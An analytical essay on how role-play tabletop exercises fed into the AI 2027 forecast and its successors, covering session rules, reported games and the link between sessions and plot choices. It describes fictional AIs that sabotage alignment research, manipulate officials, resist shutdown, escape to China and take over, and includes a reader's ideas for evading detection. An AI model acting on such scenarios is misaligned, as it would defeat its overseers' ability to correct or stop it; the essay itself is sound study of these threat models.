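# Tabletop exercises in the writing of AI narrative forecasts

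## Narrative forecasts and role-play exercises

A narrative forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence might develop, offered as a forecast or as a test of a plan. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, published in April 2025. While writing it, the authors also ran tabletop exercises, in which people spend several hours playing assigned actors (here AI companies, governments and the AI systems themselves) and decide, turn by turn, what those actors do as a situation develops. The authors used the players' decisions to judge which steps of their story were believable. Tabletop exercises also informed the AI Futures Project's July 2026 successor, *AI 2040*, which sets out what its authors think ought to happen.

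People who design role-play exercises disagree about whether an afternoon session can show how a president or a company's leadership would behave.

### Why trend lines are not enough

Scenarios about energy or climate usually come in sets. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change pairs several written storylines with modelled social and economic baselines, and a reader can compare the branches without predicting which will happen. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts such sets with "What 2026 Looks Like", a single detailed story about AI that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. A single story commits its author to one sequence of events, so later readers can check it. The writer Scott Alexander did so in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and thought that Kokotajlo had got nearly everything right. (Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*,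 so this is a friendly assessment.) Among its errors, the story placed US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, though they came in late 2022, and predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear. The export controls are the most instructive item because they were a government's decision, which Kokotajlo foresaw but dated about a year and a half too late.

Some parts of a narrative forecast can come from extrapolation. One milestone in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is the superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had found that the length of coding tasks AI systems could handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. If this growth keeps accelerating, by March 2027 AI systems will succeed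 80% of the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person years. The web edition of *AI 2027* places the superhuman coder in that month.

A forecaster cannot predict people's decisions by extrapolating trends in computing power. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Chinese intelligence believes in 2026 that it can steal a leading American model, but perhaps only once, because the theft will prompt tighter security. It must choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one that it may be unable to steal. The author has to decide what it does, just as the author has to decide whether a president nationalises an AI company, or whether executives stop using a profitable system on ambiguous evidence that it is dangerous. These decisions also affect the technical trends, since the speed of progress depends on who has which model and how hard they push it. The AI Futures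 Project therefore considers its forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and thinks progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes.

The author must also decide what goals the AI systems have. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team listed hypotheses about AI goals and put the most likely one into the story. In that hypothesis, the AI comes to value things that are useful for almost any goal, such as knowledge and influence, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

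Choosing the most likely event at every step does not produce the most likely story. Lifland's example is an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who picks the most likely outcome each month will always leave it out, but over two years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* contains too few such shocks. Adding detail also makes a story less likely to hold as a whole. A chain of ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, holds from end to end only about one time in nine. It is therefore unreasonable to expect an exercise to confirm a whole plot, and fairer to ask whether a given step is believable once the earlier steps have happened.

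### What a tabletop exercise is

Tabletop exercises come from emergency planning and military training. The Naval Postgraduate School defines one as a classroom meeting in which an organisation's staff talk through their roles and responses in an emergency, while a facilitator presents the scenario and asks questions. In NATO StratCom COE's *Constructing a Table Top Exercise*, roles can be real or "gamified", so a participant may play someone else.

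A wargame adds consequences to the players' decisions. The US Joint Staff, as quoted by the maritime security forum CIMSEC, describes a wargame as an artificial setting that represents a conflict or competition, in which players make decisions and deal with the results. NATO's wargaming handbook lists three elements of a wargame, which are players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. The exercise behind *AI 2027* is a wargame by these definitions, and its authors call it both a wargame and a tabletop exercise.

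These exercises have several parts in common. Each player has a role, which is an actor whose aims and powers the player adopts. The starting position is the state of the world the players receive, including who leads, what has leaked or gone missing, and how fast AI is improving. Play then proceeds in turns, each covering some stretch of imagined time, and one complete run from the starting position to the end is called a session. The facilitator runs the session, plays every actor who has no player, and decides what follows from the players' moves, which is called adjudication. For example, if the player for China orders the theft of an American model, the facilitator decides whether the spies succeed, how long the theft takes, and whether Washington notices. The facilitator may decide by judgment, by a rule or by dice.

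Exercises vary widely in how much of the adjudication the designer fixes in advance. Free Kriegsspiel, a form of the German war game from the 1870s onward, may use tables to govern movement but has no rules for resolving battles. The Naval Postgraduate School quotes a handbook definition in which two sides explain their opposing courses of action to an umpire, who decides which will prevail based on historical precedent, experience, debate and personal judgment. At the other extreme, written rules, point totals and dice determine nearly everything.

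Free-form play lets people try moves that no designer thought of, which helps when the subject is a technology that does not exist yet, but every outcome depends on one person's judgment. Fixed rules can be inspected and make sessions comparable, but they reflect the designer's beliefs about the world and work badly in situations the designer did not foresee. Some exercises have changed how much they rely on fixed rules. Intelligence Rising, in which players act for states and companies racing to build powerful AI, began in 2018 as free-form play and became more rigid in 2019.

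The Joint Staff's list of good practice, also in CIMSEC, includes using rules that don't favor one side and running the game repeatedly, since repetition brings new insights. Both matter for anyone who wants to learn from the results.

### The plot of *AI 2027*

OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals, builds AI agents that speed up AI research. China, which is short of chips, pools its researchers and computing power behind one company, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. In March OpenBrain completes Agent-3, a superhuman coder. By September its successor, Agent-4, surpasses every human AI researcher and has goals of its own. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. Agent-4 also plans to make the next model loyal to itself. A whistleblower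 tells the press, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of the government and the military. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is equally hostile to human interests, arrange a sham peace and merge into a common successor. That successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

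In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers help expose Agent-4, and OpenBrain shuts it down and rebuilds with models whose reasoning people can read. Those models lead to a superintelligence that obeys the committee and makes a deal with China's AI. Prosperity follows, and very few people control the technology.

Both endings start from the same evidence, the same Chinese threat and the same ten people. Whether humanity survives or goes extinct depends on which side two committee members take. The outcome of the vote is purely a narrative choice, and one might hope to learn something about such a step by watching informed people argue in character.

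### Who wrote it, and how

*AI 2027* (2025) lists five authors: Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Larsen had founded an AI policy group, and Dean, then a student, specialised in computing hardware. These four wrote the content, and Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more readable. The vividness of a scene is therefore weak evidence of how much research supports it.

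*AI 2027* states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and recommends neither of its endings. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match human experts across the board, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace in the story, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. That is a respectable record for the part of the story that rests on trends, but it doesn't cover the theft, the committee or the vote, which all take place in 2027.

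Work began in early 2024 with a draft that was mostly Lifland's. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and about nine more months of writing followed. The authors wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They say they discarded the result and started over many times, and that they were not aiming for any particular conclusion. This process produced the race ending. They then returned to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

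Lifland said on AXRP that the team tried for some time to write a plausible good ending in which a pause of two or three months was too short to solve alignment. Every attempt needed geopolitical assumptions that they could not believe. The published slowdown ending therefore depends on luck, and Lifland agreed with the interviewer that humanity fares better in it than it could reasonably expect.

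Writing forward in this way ties each step to the ones before it, which helps consistency but makes late corrections difficult. In early 2024 OpenAI seemed to be ahead of the field, so the authors gave their story one dominant company, OpenBrain. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but they kept OpenBrain's clear lead because changing it would have affected the whole text. Features of the plot can thus survive because they were hard to remove. This makes the influence of the exercises harder to trace, since a session could have changed the authors' minds on a point they then left as it was in the text.

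The reported number of sessions varies. The introduction to the web edition credits approximately 25 tabletop exercises, along with feedback from more than 100 people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says in one passage that "more than a dozen" exercises informed the story and in another that over 30 iterations were run. These passages may have been written at different times, which would explain the difference, though the authors do not say so.

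### Three views of what sessions provide

One argument for tabletop exercises is that they show which steps in a forecast are plausible. A move is plausible enough to include if people who know the field repeatedly make it from the same starting position because it serves the actor they are playing. A writer should doubt any step that no player is willing to take. The AI Futures Project reports that the exercise informed its own thinking, and that of many participants, about how advanced AI might arrive.

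Other designers make the smaller claim that sessions explore possibilities and train participants but do not forecast. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues present Intelligence Rising as a "scenario exploration exercise about possible AI futures". In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe four runs of an exercise about a robot insurgency, in which players formed a mock National Security Council committee. The purpose was to learn how the United States should prepare and respond.

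The most sceptical view is that sessions reproduce their designers' assumptions. According to *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, an account of one session, AI abilities in the exercise advance at the pace that *AI 2027* forecast, so players feeling rushed is not independent evidence that real events will be rushed. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who had played in one of the group's wargames complained that the response to creative strategies seemed limited by the game master's need to make quick calls. Sceptics worry that much of what looks like insight is a game artefact, a result of the rules, the starting position or the people in the room rather than the incentives of the real actors.

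## How a session of the AI 2027 exercise is run

A session takes 8 to 14 players and about four hours. The AI Futures Project runs sessions on request and invites others to run their own. The clearest outline of the procedure is *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a 2026 event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. The full rules are harder to find. When the exercise's designers advertised for a developer in 2025 in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a reader asked whether a write-up existed, since the public summary contained so little about the mechanics. In 2026 another reader, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, still hoped the designers would publish the rules.

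### Roles and turns

The Montréal listing has six roles: the US government, the leadership of the leading AI company, that company's safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. A full group of players needs more roles, so facilitators add new ones or split existing ones. At the session described in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, different people played the president and the chief of staff, and one person represented the whole AI safety community. Other sessions have had a player for Europe or for America's allies.

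The facilitator's division of roles affects which disagreements can happen between players. Different people play the company's safety team and its leadership, so the safety team has to persuade the leadership and may fail. If a single player represents China, that player alone has to work through any argument between Chinese hawks and doves, like the one in the published story in August 2027.

Players should do what their actor would realistically do, given what that actor knows and wants, rather than play to win. The Montréal organisers describe the aim as building "the most plausible branch of the future we can". Someone playing a company's chief executive may privately think the company should stop training its models, but should stop only if the real chief executive would. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes the same choice in another AI game, and reports that playing without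 win conditions felt more scientific but less satisfying.

Acting on "what that actor knows" is hard for players because the recommended background reading is *AI 2027*. Someone playing the president has probably read the story and must behave as if they hadn't.

Turns last about 30 minutes and cover one to three months of imagined time. The facilitator, whom the Montréal group calls "Reality", rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. Suppose the American player orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. In the published story such attacks do little damage, because China has cut its main datacentre off from outside networks. In a session the facilitator would have to weigh that fact, make their own estimate of the chance of success (say one in four) and roll the dice to decide the result.

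A four-hour session has time for at most eight half-hour turns, and fewer once the facilitator has briefed the players and led a closing discussion. With twelve players, the facilitator has an average of two and a half minutes per player each turn to hear a plan, judge it and report what happened. Sessions can overrun. The player who complained of hurried rulings in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* recalled one that lasted more than six hours, and thought a similar 90-minute game had taught about as much.

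### The alignment roll

At the start, the person playing the AIs rolls dice or makes a random draw, called here the alignment roll, to learn what the AI character values. The exercise's designers leave this to chance because they think nobody yet knows how to make an AI system want what its developers intend. In one later session, the possibilities included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. The AI player then pursues the resulting goals, and the other players must decide how far to trust a system whose goals they cannot look up.

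One person also has to represent a huge number of AI copies. In that later session, the AI player treated copies with different instructions from their operators as separate factions, which often came into conflict. Each faction's influence depended on how much computing power it ran on. The copies in OpenAI's datacentres began as about 20% of all AIs and at one point made up slightly more than half. The five largest factions together controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, so the players could treat the world as having a handful of important AIs and many minor ones. One reader objected that this was still too few, because he expected future AIs to take most of their goals from their operators' instructions, which would produce thousands or millions of AIs with separate aims.

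### Where play begins

The best-documented version starts at April 2027 in the published story, a month after OpenBrain completes its superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project chose that date because it is the last point in the story that seems to them at all like a robust prediction. They think major government intervention is unlikely before a company has automated its research engineers' work. They also think no AI company will soon have security good enough to stop China, and that the race is tightening. After April 2027, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

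April 2027 is a sensible point for players to take over, but the first reason given for choosing it is a prediction about how governments will behave. A session that starts then cannot test whether the US government would have stepped in earlier or whether the Chinese theft would have succeeded, because both are settled before play begins.

The players take over at a point in the AI Futures Project's story when OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The company's algorithms improve only about four times faster than they would without AI, because coding is not the only bottleneck. The White House has added military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. American cyberattacks on DeepCent have failed, and both countries have moved forces around Taiwan. Agent-3 fabricates less data as training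 continues, but OpenBrain's safety team cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. The company has not released Agent-2 or Agent-3, so the public knows little about any of this.

In the exercise, China seems to steal a more advanced AI than it does in the story. The story has China steal Agent-2, the superhuman coder's predecessor. In the AI Futures Project's summary of the exercise, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China "has managed to steal the AI's weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) and can run its own version. Taken literally, this gives the players a closer race than the one in the story, where by August China's AIs speed up its research by a factor of 10 and OpenBrain's speed up American research by a factor of 25. The difference may only be a result of compressing the plot into a brief summary.

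The starting date has moved later along with the forecasts. A version played in November 2024 put the takeoff, when AI rapidly accelerates its own development, in 2026. The start moved to April 2027 in the published story, and the version run by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance starts in January 2028. The technology at the start has changed less. The Montréal version opens with an AI that codes as well as the company's best engineers and matches human experts on a widening range of other tasks, which is roughly a superhuman coder with broader skills.

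January 2028 also fits the AI Futures Project's revisions to its forecast. In July 2025 the project reported changes that moved the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, while keeping 2027 as a serious possibility. Lifland and Kokotajlo later estimated that progress was running at 65 to 75% of the story's pace. At that pace, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman coder become 31 to 35, which puts its arrival between November 2027 and March 2028. Nobody has said that the Montréal date was chosen this way, but the match suggests that the exercise is following the forecast. Other variants change the politics, for instance by making the American or Chinese government unusually competent and unusually worried about AI.

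### The games at The Curve

In November 2024, five months before *AI 2027* appeared, two groups played Kokotajlo's exercise at The Curve, a conference meant to bring together people who worry about AI and people who disagree with them. One player was Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI.

This version of the exercise used real companies and leaders instead of the published story's fictional ones. Mowshowitz played OpenAI as its chief executive, Sam Altman, who he assumed would be in full control of the company by then. During the game, the American AI effort became a single project, and a die roll decided the power struggle over who would lead it. Altman lost, and Mowshowitz then played Elon Musk. In reality, such a contest might last many months and involve boards, courts, investors and the president's personal preferences. The roll allowed play to continue, but Mowshowitz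 had to switch from Altman's incentives to Musk's partway through.

Mowshowitz, for example, followed the instruction to be realistic when he dealt with safety. He gave OpenAI's alignment team what it insisted on and took its worries seriously, which he thought gave Altman the benefit of the doubt. He did no more because he did not believe Altman would have.

At one point Mowshowitz's side tried to take its alignment concerns to the president, but the woman playing Donald Trump was busy with geopolitics and did not respond. Mowshowitz enjoyed the realism of this, and presidents do miss warnings. It could equally have been an artefact of the game, because one person was conducting US foreign policy in half-hour turns without the staff who decide which warnings reach the president. A session with a separate chief of staff might have gone differently, and we can't determine from one game which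 explanation is right.

The researcher Jan Kulveit played the AIs at this table. Mowshowitz was most struck by how strongly the situation pushed people to hand decisions over to the AIs. He thought the AIs needed no manipulation beyond appearing helpful and aligned, because anyone who refused to delegate would lose to someone who did, unless everyone agreed to hold back. The player for NATO and America's allies had less influence, and kept joking that those countries had made themselves thoroughly irrelevant.

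Late in the game the players arranged a pause in AI development, but it was too loose to have worked. Humanity did well anyway, because the alignment roll had given the AIs something close to true morality as their goal. Mowshowitz considered misaligned AIs far more likely in such a situation, and thought the game would have ended badly with them. He also thought the players could have wasted their good luck, so he did not credit the good ending to the roll alone.

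He also noticed how much depended on assumptions about the technology, especially about when AIs become superhumanly persuasive. An AI that gains this ability early in the game has many more turns in which to influence officials.

At the other table, the person playing the AIs disagreed with most people at such conferences much more strongly than Mowshowitz did. This choice of player is a useful check, since someone who expects AI to be dangerous may unintentionally play it that way.

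### How sessions end

Most sessions end with the development of superintelligence. In the published story, this happens in December 2027, about eight months after play begins, so a session can reach it even if most turns cover little more than a month.

The AI Futures Project describes a wide range of events during its sessions. Every session has had cyberattacks, which is unsurprising because the starting position includes a major theft of AI technology. In some sessions China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate into a third world war. Governments sometimes fail to act and leave power with the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions and not in others, and the alignment roll makes this variation likely whatever the humans do. The project does not give counts for the outcomes that vary, so readers cannot tell how often, for example, China invaded Taiwan.

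The players' own judgment can also determine the ending. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account of a session in Washington, describes an AI that rebelled openly and gave the players the clearest warning they could have hoped for. They responded with an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end of the game, the players largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people.

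The participant concluded, "We lost," although the AI had not yet taken over when play stopped. That judgment depended on the group's forecast of what would happen next, and a group with different views about AI might have called the same position a narrow victory. The participant later pointed out a drawback of the shutdown, which had also removed any AIs that might have been able to compete with the hidden one.

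### How many sessions, and who played

The two session counts may cover different periods. About 25 exercises informed the story, so that count should cover the period up to April 2025. The AI Futures Project has run the exercise over 30 times in total, which could include sessions held after publication. Neither count has a stated cut-off date, so this is only the most natural reading.

According to the story's credits, "more than a dozen" exercises involved "hundreds of different people". With 8 to 14 players each, thirteen sessions would have 104 to 182 places, too few for hundreds of different people unless some sessions were much larger than usual. Twenty-five sessions would have 200 to 350, which fits the number of participants better, so "more than a dozen" is probably an old or cautious figure.

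Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. The Washington session included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. Few early players seem to have had a background in national security. At The Curve, Mowshowitz heard of only one earlier game with such players. It had apparently gone in a rather hopeful direction in key ways, and he wanted to see whether that would happen again.

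At least one session took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants describe what happened but not reveal who attended or who said what. This probably helps officials and company employees play frankly. It also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether players had experience relevant to their roles, such as whether the person who played the president had worked in the White House.

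In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the designers proposed an online version in which language models could play the other characters, so that no human facilitator would be needed. They hoped that millions of people would eventually try it, and expected it to look and feel very different from the in-person exercise.

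## The authors' view that sessions show which plot steps are plausible, and what changed in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors' main claim for their exercises is that playing made them specific. They make it where the committee in AI 2027 is about to vote on Agent-4. From there on they are guessing at the strategy of AI systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. They think the story would have lost much of its value if they had stopped at the abstract claim that such an intelligent AI would find some way to win. They write that, through their research and their exercises, "we were forced to be much more concrete than in usual discussions", and they credit this with giving them a much better sense of the strategic landscape.

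A session can show whether a plot step is plausible because the players have to be specific. The person playing the AIs has to say what the copies do this month, not just that they find a way to win, and the facilitator has to decide whether anyone notices. The race ending has the kind of detail that this process would produce. In it, Agent-5 gains power through office politics, lobbying and good advice, and the authors deliberately avoid claiming that it could talk anyone into anything. They think this part of the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

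Playing with other people also helps because a writer working alone decides both the move and the response, and can choose whichever response keeps the plot going. In the slowdown ending, for example, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. This works because the rivals' leaders file no lawsuits, accept token payments and take places in the merged project. The authors concede in a footnote that resistance from these executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In a session, each executive could be played by a different person, who would stand to lose a company. If most of them took the deal, the writer would have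 some reason to believe the step. If they sued, the writer would have to work out what the courts did next.

A session also tests a decision against more than one reply. In the race ending of AI 2027, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in late 2027 in exchange for a pause, partly because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning, and the president nods, which settles the matter in the scenario. In a session, the player for China could improve the offer, take it to America's allies or threaten Taiwan, and the player for the president would have to answer each time. A refusal that the player maintains over several turns, in several sessions, has more support than one a writer settles in a sentence.

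A session can help the authors judge which plot steps are plausible without predicting anything. The AI Futures Project defends scenario writing on similar grounds. It says that filling in the whole picture makes its authors notice new questions, or realise that a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought, and it compares the work to the US military's practice of gaming out conflicts over Taiwan. If sessions had this effect on the authors, there should be places in the story where a session changed their minds.

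### What the authors credit to sessions

There are very few such places on record. The web edition's introduction lists wargames among the things that informed the story, along with trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. The introduction to the PDF edition credits background research, expert interviews and trend extrapolation, and leaves the exercises out. In the rest of the PDF edition, which includes the footnotes and 23 appendices, the authors mention their own exercises once, in the passage about being concrete. (The word "wargame" appears in one other place, a footnote in which the fictional Agent-5 proves to be America's best strategist.)

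The authors do not attribute any event in the published text to a session. In an online reply to a reader, they cited sessions to defend one choice, Agent-4's failure to resist being shut down. The other major choices have no documented link to a session, although the authors often give other reasons for them.

| Story choice | Reason the authors give | Documented link to a session |
|---|---|---|
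| China steals Agent-2 | A technical account of how spies with inside help could copy the model | None |
| The Pentagon hires OpenBrain under one particular type of contract | They wanted something specific, and are not confident it is the likeliest type | None |
| Agent-4 does not try to escape its datacentre | Someone would eventually notice, and the cost would outweigh the benefit | None |
| OpenBrain catches Agent-4 scheming | A best guess at how hard the leading company will look | None |
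| Rival executives accept the merger | The government can buy them off with places in the new structure | None |
| Agent-4 does not resist the slowdown | Its skills may be uneven, the committee may act in secret, and resisting is risky | Sessions cited in its defence |
| American and Chinese AIs strike a deal | They can jointly design a successor that enforces the terms | None |

The authors acknowledge that some of these choices are very uncertain. They think it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4, and that the leading company might put significantly more or less effort into looking than OpenBrain does. They also list reasons a hostile AI might try to escape after all. It might struggle to give its successor the goals it wants, or expect a company in a hurry to respond weakly if it were caught. Copies outside the datacentre would also no longer need human approval before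 acting.

In roughly 25 sessions, some players must have had AIs whose goals conflicted with their developers', and each of those players had to decide whether to escape or stay put. A count of those decisions, with the players' reasons, would be far more useful to readers than the statement that exercises informed the story. The authors have the experience to give at least a rough count, but the story and its notes do not include one.

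Sessions that begin in April 2027 could not have tested the theft or the Pentagon contract, since both come earlier. They would most likely have informed the events from May to December 2027, when governments become involved and the AIs begin to act for themselves.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander lists the opinions he revised after working on the scenario, speaking only for himself. The first is that AI hacking will frighten people before AI bioterrorism does. One of his reasons, that AIs are already improving especially quickly at coding, is an argument from technical trends. Alexander also thinks the project's five research supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a researched contribution to debate. The supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security. None is about government decision-making,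 where role-play should help most.

The project documents other kinds of change in the web edition, where dated notes about the forecasts explain what changed and why. One from December 2025 says that the team replaced a graph because it had made a mistake in generating the original curve. None of these notes concerns a session.

### Why Agent-4 does not resist

The only choice an author has defended by pointing to sessions matters a great deal to the slowdown ending. After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory bank that half a million copies of Agent-4 have been using to communicate. The copies now have to message each other in English, which weaker AIs can read. Researchers then question isolated older versions of Agent-4 about its past work. Because these versions cannot agree on a story, they contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain's leaders enough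 evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

This works only if Agent-4 stays passive while people debate what to do about it, but AI 2027 also gives it a motive to act. Individual copies do not mind being switched off, which happens routinely in research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand its influence.

In an online discussion of AI 2027, a reader asked why Agent-4 would not intervene, and in particular why it would let OpenBrain lock the memory bank without fighting back. The reader noted that Agent-4 knows the techniques for detecting misalignment and handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it could probably read the staff's messages about having caught it.

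One of the authors replied that this was a good objection and that he had considered it before deciding to keep the story as it was. He thought the story could still make sense for a few reasons. Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but much worse at corporate politics. The committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could react. Trying to escape or hack the company earlier, while staff were still collecting evidence, would have been extremely risky. If Agent-4 were persuasive enough to get the outcome it wanted, the result would be something like the race ending, so he suggested treating the objection as a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely.

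The reader was not satisfied, because doing nothing is also risky for Agent-4 if there is a significant chance that the committee will vote to slow down. The reader suggested several quieter ways Agent-4 could protect itself or influence the decision, and thought the story needed to explain why it tried none of them. The reader also doubted that the company could keep the lock secret, since someone would have to plan, code and test it on systems Agent-4 was guarding.

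The author replied that none of the suggested responses had happened in the wargames, and added that this might reflect a lack of imagination among the players. He agreed that the strategies were plausible but was not sure they were low-risk. He also called the objection the best the team had received so far.

In this candid exchange, the sessions play only a small part in the defence. The author's main arguments are about Agent-4's abilities and the risks it faces, and he would have had them without running any exercises. He later reports that players had not tried certain moves, but immediately gives a reason to discount this. He does not rely heavily on the absence of those moves across some 25 sessions, and what that absence can prove is a separate problem.

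The exchange also supports the claim that other people think of moves a lone writer would miss, since someone outside the team proposed moves that the story had not dealt with. But that person was a reader with the finished text and time to think, and none of the players had tried those moves. On the one point where the two methods can be compared, written criticism produced more new moves than role-play did.

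An AI player resisted in at least one session, the Washington game that ended with an AI in hiding. This shows that players can imagine an AI that survives a shutdown. It does not contradict the author, who was talking about particular strategies and may have written before the session took place.

### A later story in which Agent-4 fights back

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) takes up the same question, reusing the setting and dates of *AI 2027* with two main changes. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, because the real race looked close at the start of 2026. Agent-4 also no longer accepts its fate, because the project considers it plausible that such a system would not "go down without a fight". Among the smaller changes, alignment is slightly easier, the US government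 responds somewhat more competently, and AI persuasion matters more.

Many of the original events still happen. Staff circulate a memo about Agent-4, a whistleblower leaks it in October 2027, OpenBrain locks the shared memory bank, and Agent-4 is eventually shut down at the company. But Agent-4 has expected all this and planned for it. By the time OpenBrain locks the memory bank, a copy of Agent-4 is already running in China and has allied with the leading Chinese AI, so the American shutdown comes too late. Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself around the world and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance.

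In the original slowdown ending, locking the memory bank begins humanity's recovery. In the later scenario, the same measure achieves very little because one actor made a different decision a few weeks earlier. The AI Futures Project also changed the number of competitors and several other assumptions, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that much of the slowdown ending depended on the step the reader had questioned.

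There is no sign that sessions produced the change. The scenario came out of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its acknowledgements credit Lifland, Kokotajlo and the rest of the team with helping to shape it, another person with helping to conceive it, and seven more with feedback and discussion, but do not mention a tabletop exercise. The introduction bases the closer race on the state of the industry, and Agent-4's resistance on a judgement about what is plausible. Agent-4's central move closely resembles one of the reader's suggestions, although the acknowledgements do not mention that exchange either.

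Sessions could still have had an indirect influence. Kokotajlo and Lifland had by then seen many people play misaligned AIs, and they may have drawn on that experience when they commented on drafts. But as far as is documented, the story in which Agent-4 resists developed from *AI 2027* through writing and criticism.

### Cyberattacks, Taiwan and world war

Comparing the plot of AI 2027 with the outcomes of the sessions is another way to look for the sessions' influence. The AI Futures Project reports cyberattacks in every session, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a world war in a few.

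The plot includes many cyberattacks, and in the slowdown ending the US and China keep trying to sabotage each other's AI projects. By early 2028, American attacks and the precautions China takes against them are slowing Chinese progress by 40%.

China never invades Taiwan in AI 2027, though the possibility comes up repeatedly. Chinese officials discuss a blockade or an invasion in mid-2026. In August 2027, Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan because its chipmaker TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. In the slowdown ending, China is preparing to invade in December 2027 and considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown.

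The characters also avoid a world war. The Pentagon draws up plans for physical attacks on Chinese datacentres, but the president does not use them. (In one later session, players destroyed datacentres with non-nuclear missiles and wiped out much of the world's computing power.) In the race ending, a huge arms build-up finishes in a sham peace. In the slowdown ending, the president chooses in early 2028 to race for military dominance, hoping that China will not start a war, and a treaty removes the danger that summer.

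The plot therefore includes what happens in every session and leaves out what happens in only some, as one would expect from authors who pick the most likely event at each step. If China invaded Taiwan in a quarter of sessions, for example, a writer could take those sessions seriously and still leave the invasion out.

The same pattern could easily have arisen without any sessions. The starting position already makes cyberattacks likely, and Alexander's argument from coding ability supports the same conclusion. Anyone writing about American and Chinese competition over chips would also think of Taiwan. The match between plot and sessions is therefore poor evidence that the sessions shaped the plot, and the lack of an invasion in the plot is equally poor evidence that the authors ignored the sessions.

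Because the story leaves out the invasion, OpenBrain loses its lead when it slows down, and by December 2027 DeepCent's AIs are about as capable as its own. OpenBrain recovers because the merger with its rivals has given it five times as much computing power. By February 2028 its AIs speed up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's.

In a discussion of *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a reader pointed out that a war could end America's lead in computing power. If America lost its supply of chips from Taiwan, China might end up with about as much. Neither side would then have a lead that gave it time to fix a misaligned AI, and the reader expected disaster. The reader asked Kokotajlo's team to publish the exercise's rules, revise its forecast of computing power to allow for this possibility, or both.

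If that argument is right, sessions in which China invades Taiwan are evidence about whether the slowdown ending could work at all. Even if invasions are too rare to include in the main plot, they can show how fragile it is. It would help to know what happened after each invasion, for instance whether an American company ever slowed down once it could no longer get new chips.

### Too many influences to separate

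The sessions probably had some effect on the story, since the authors say the exercises informed it and have no obvious reason to invent this. That effect is hard to isolate because so many other things informed the story too.

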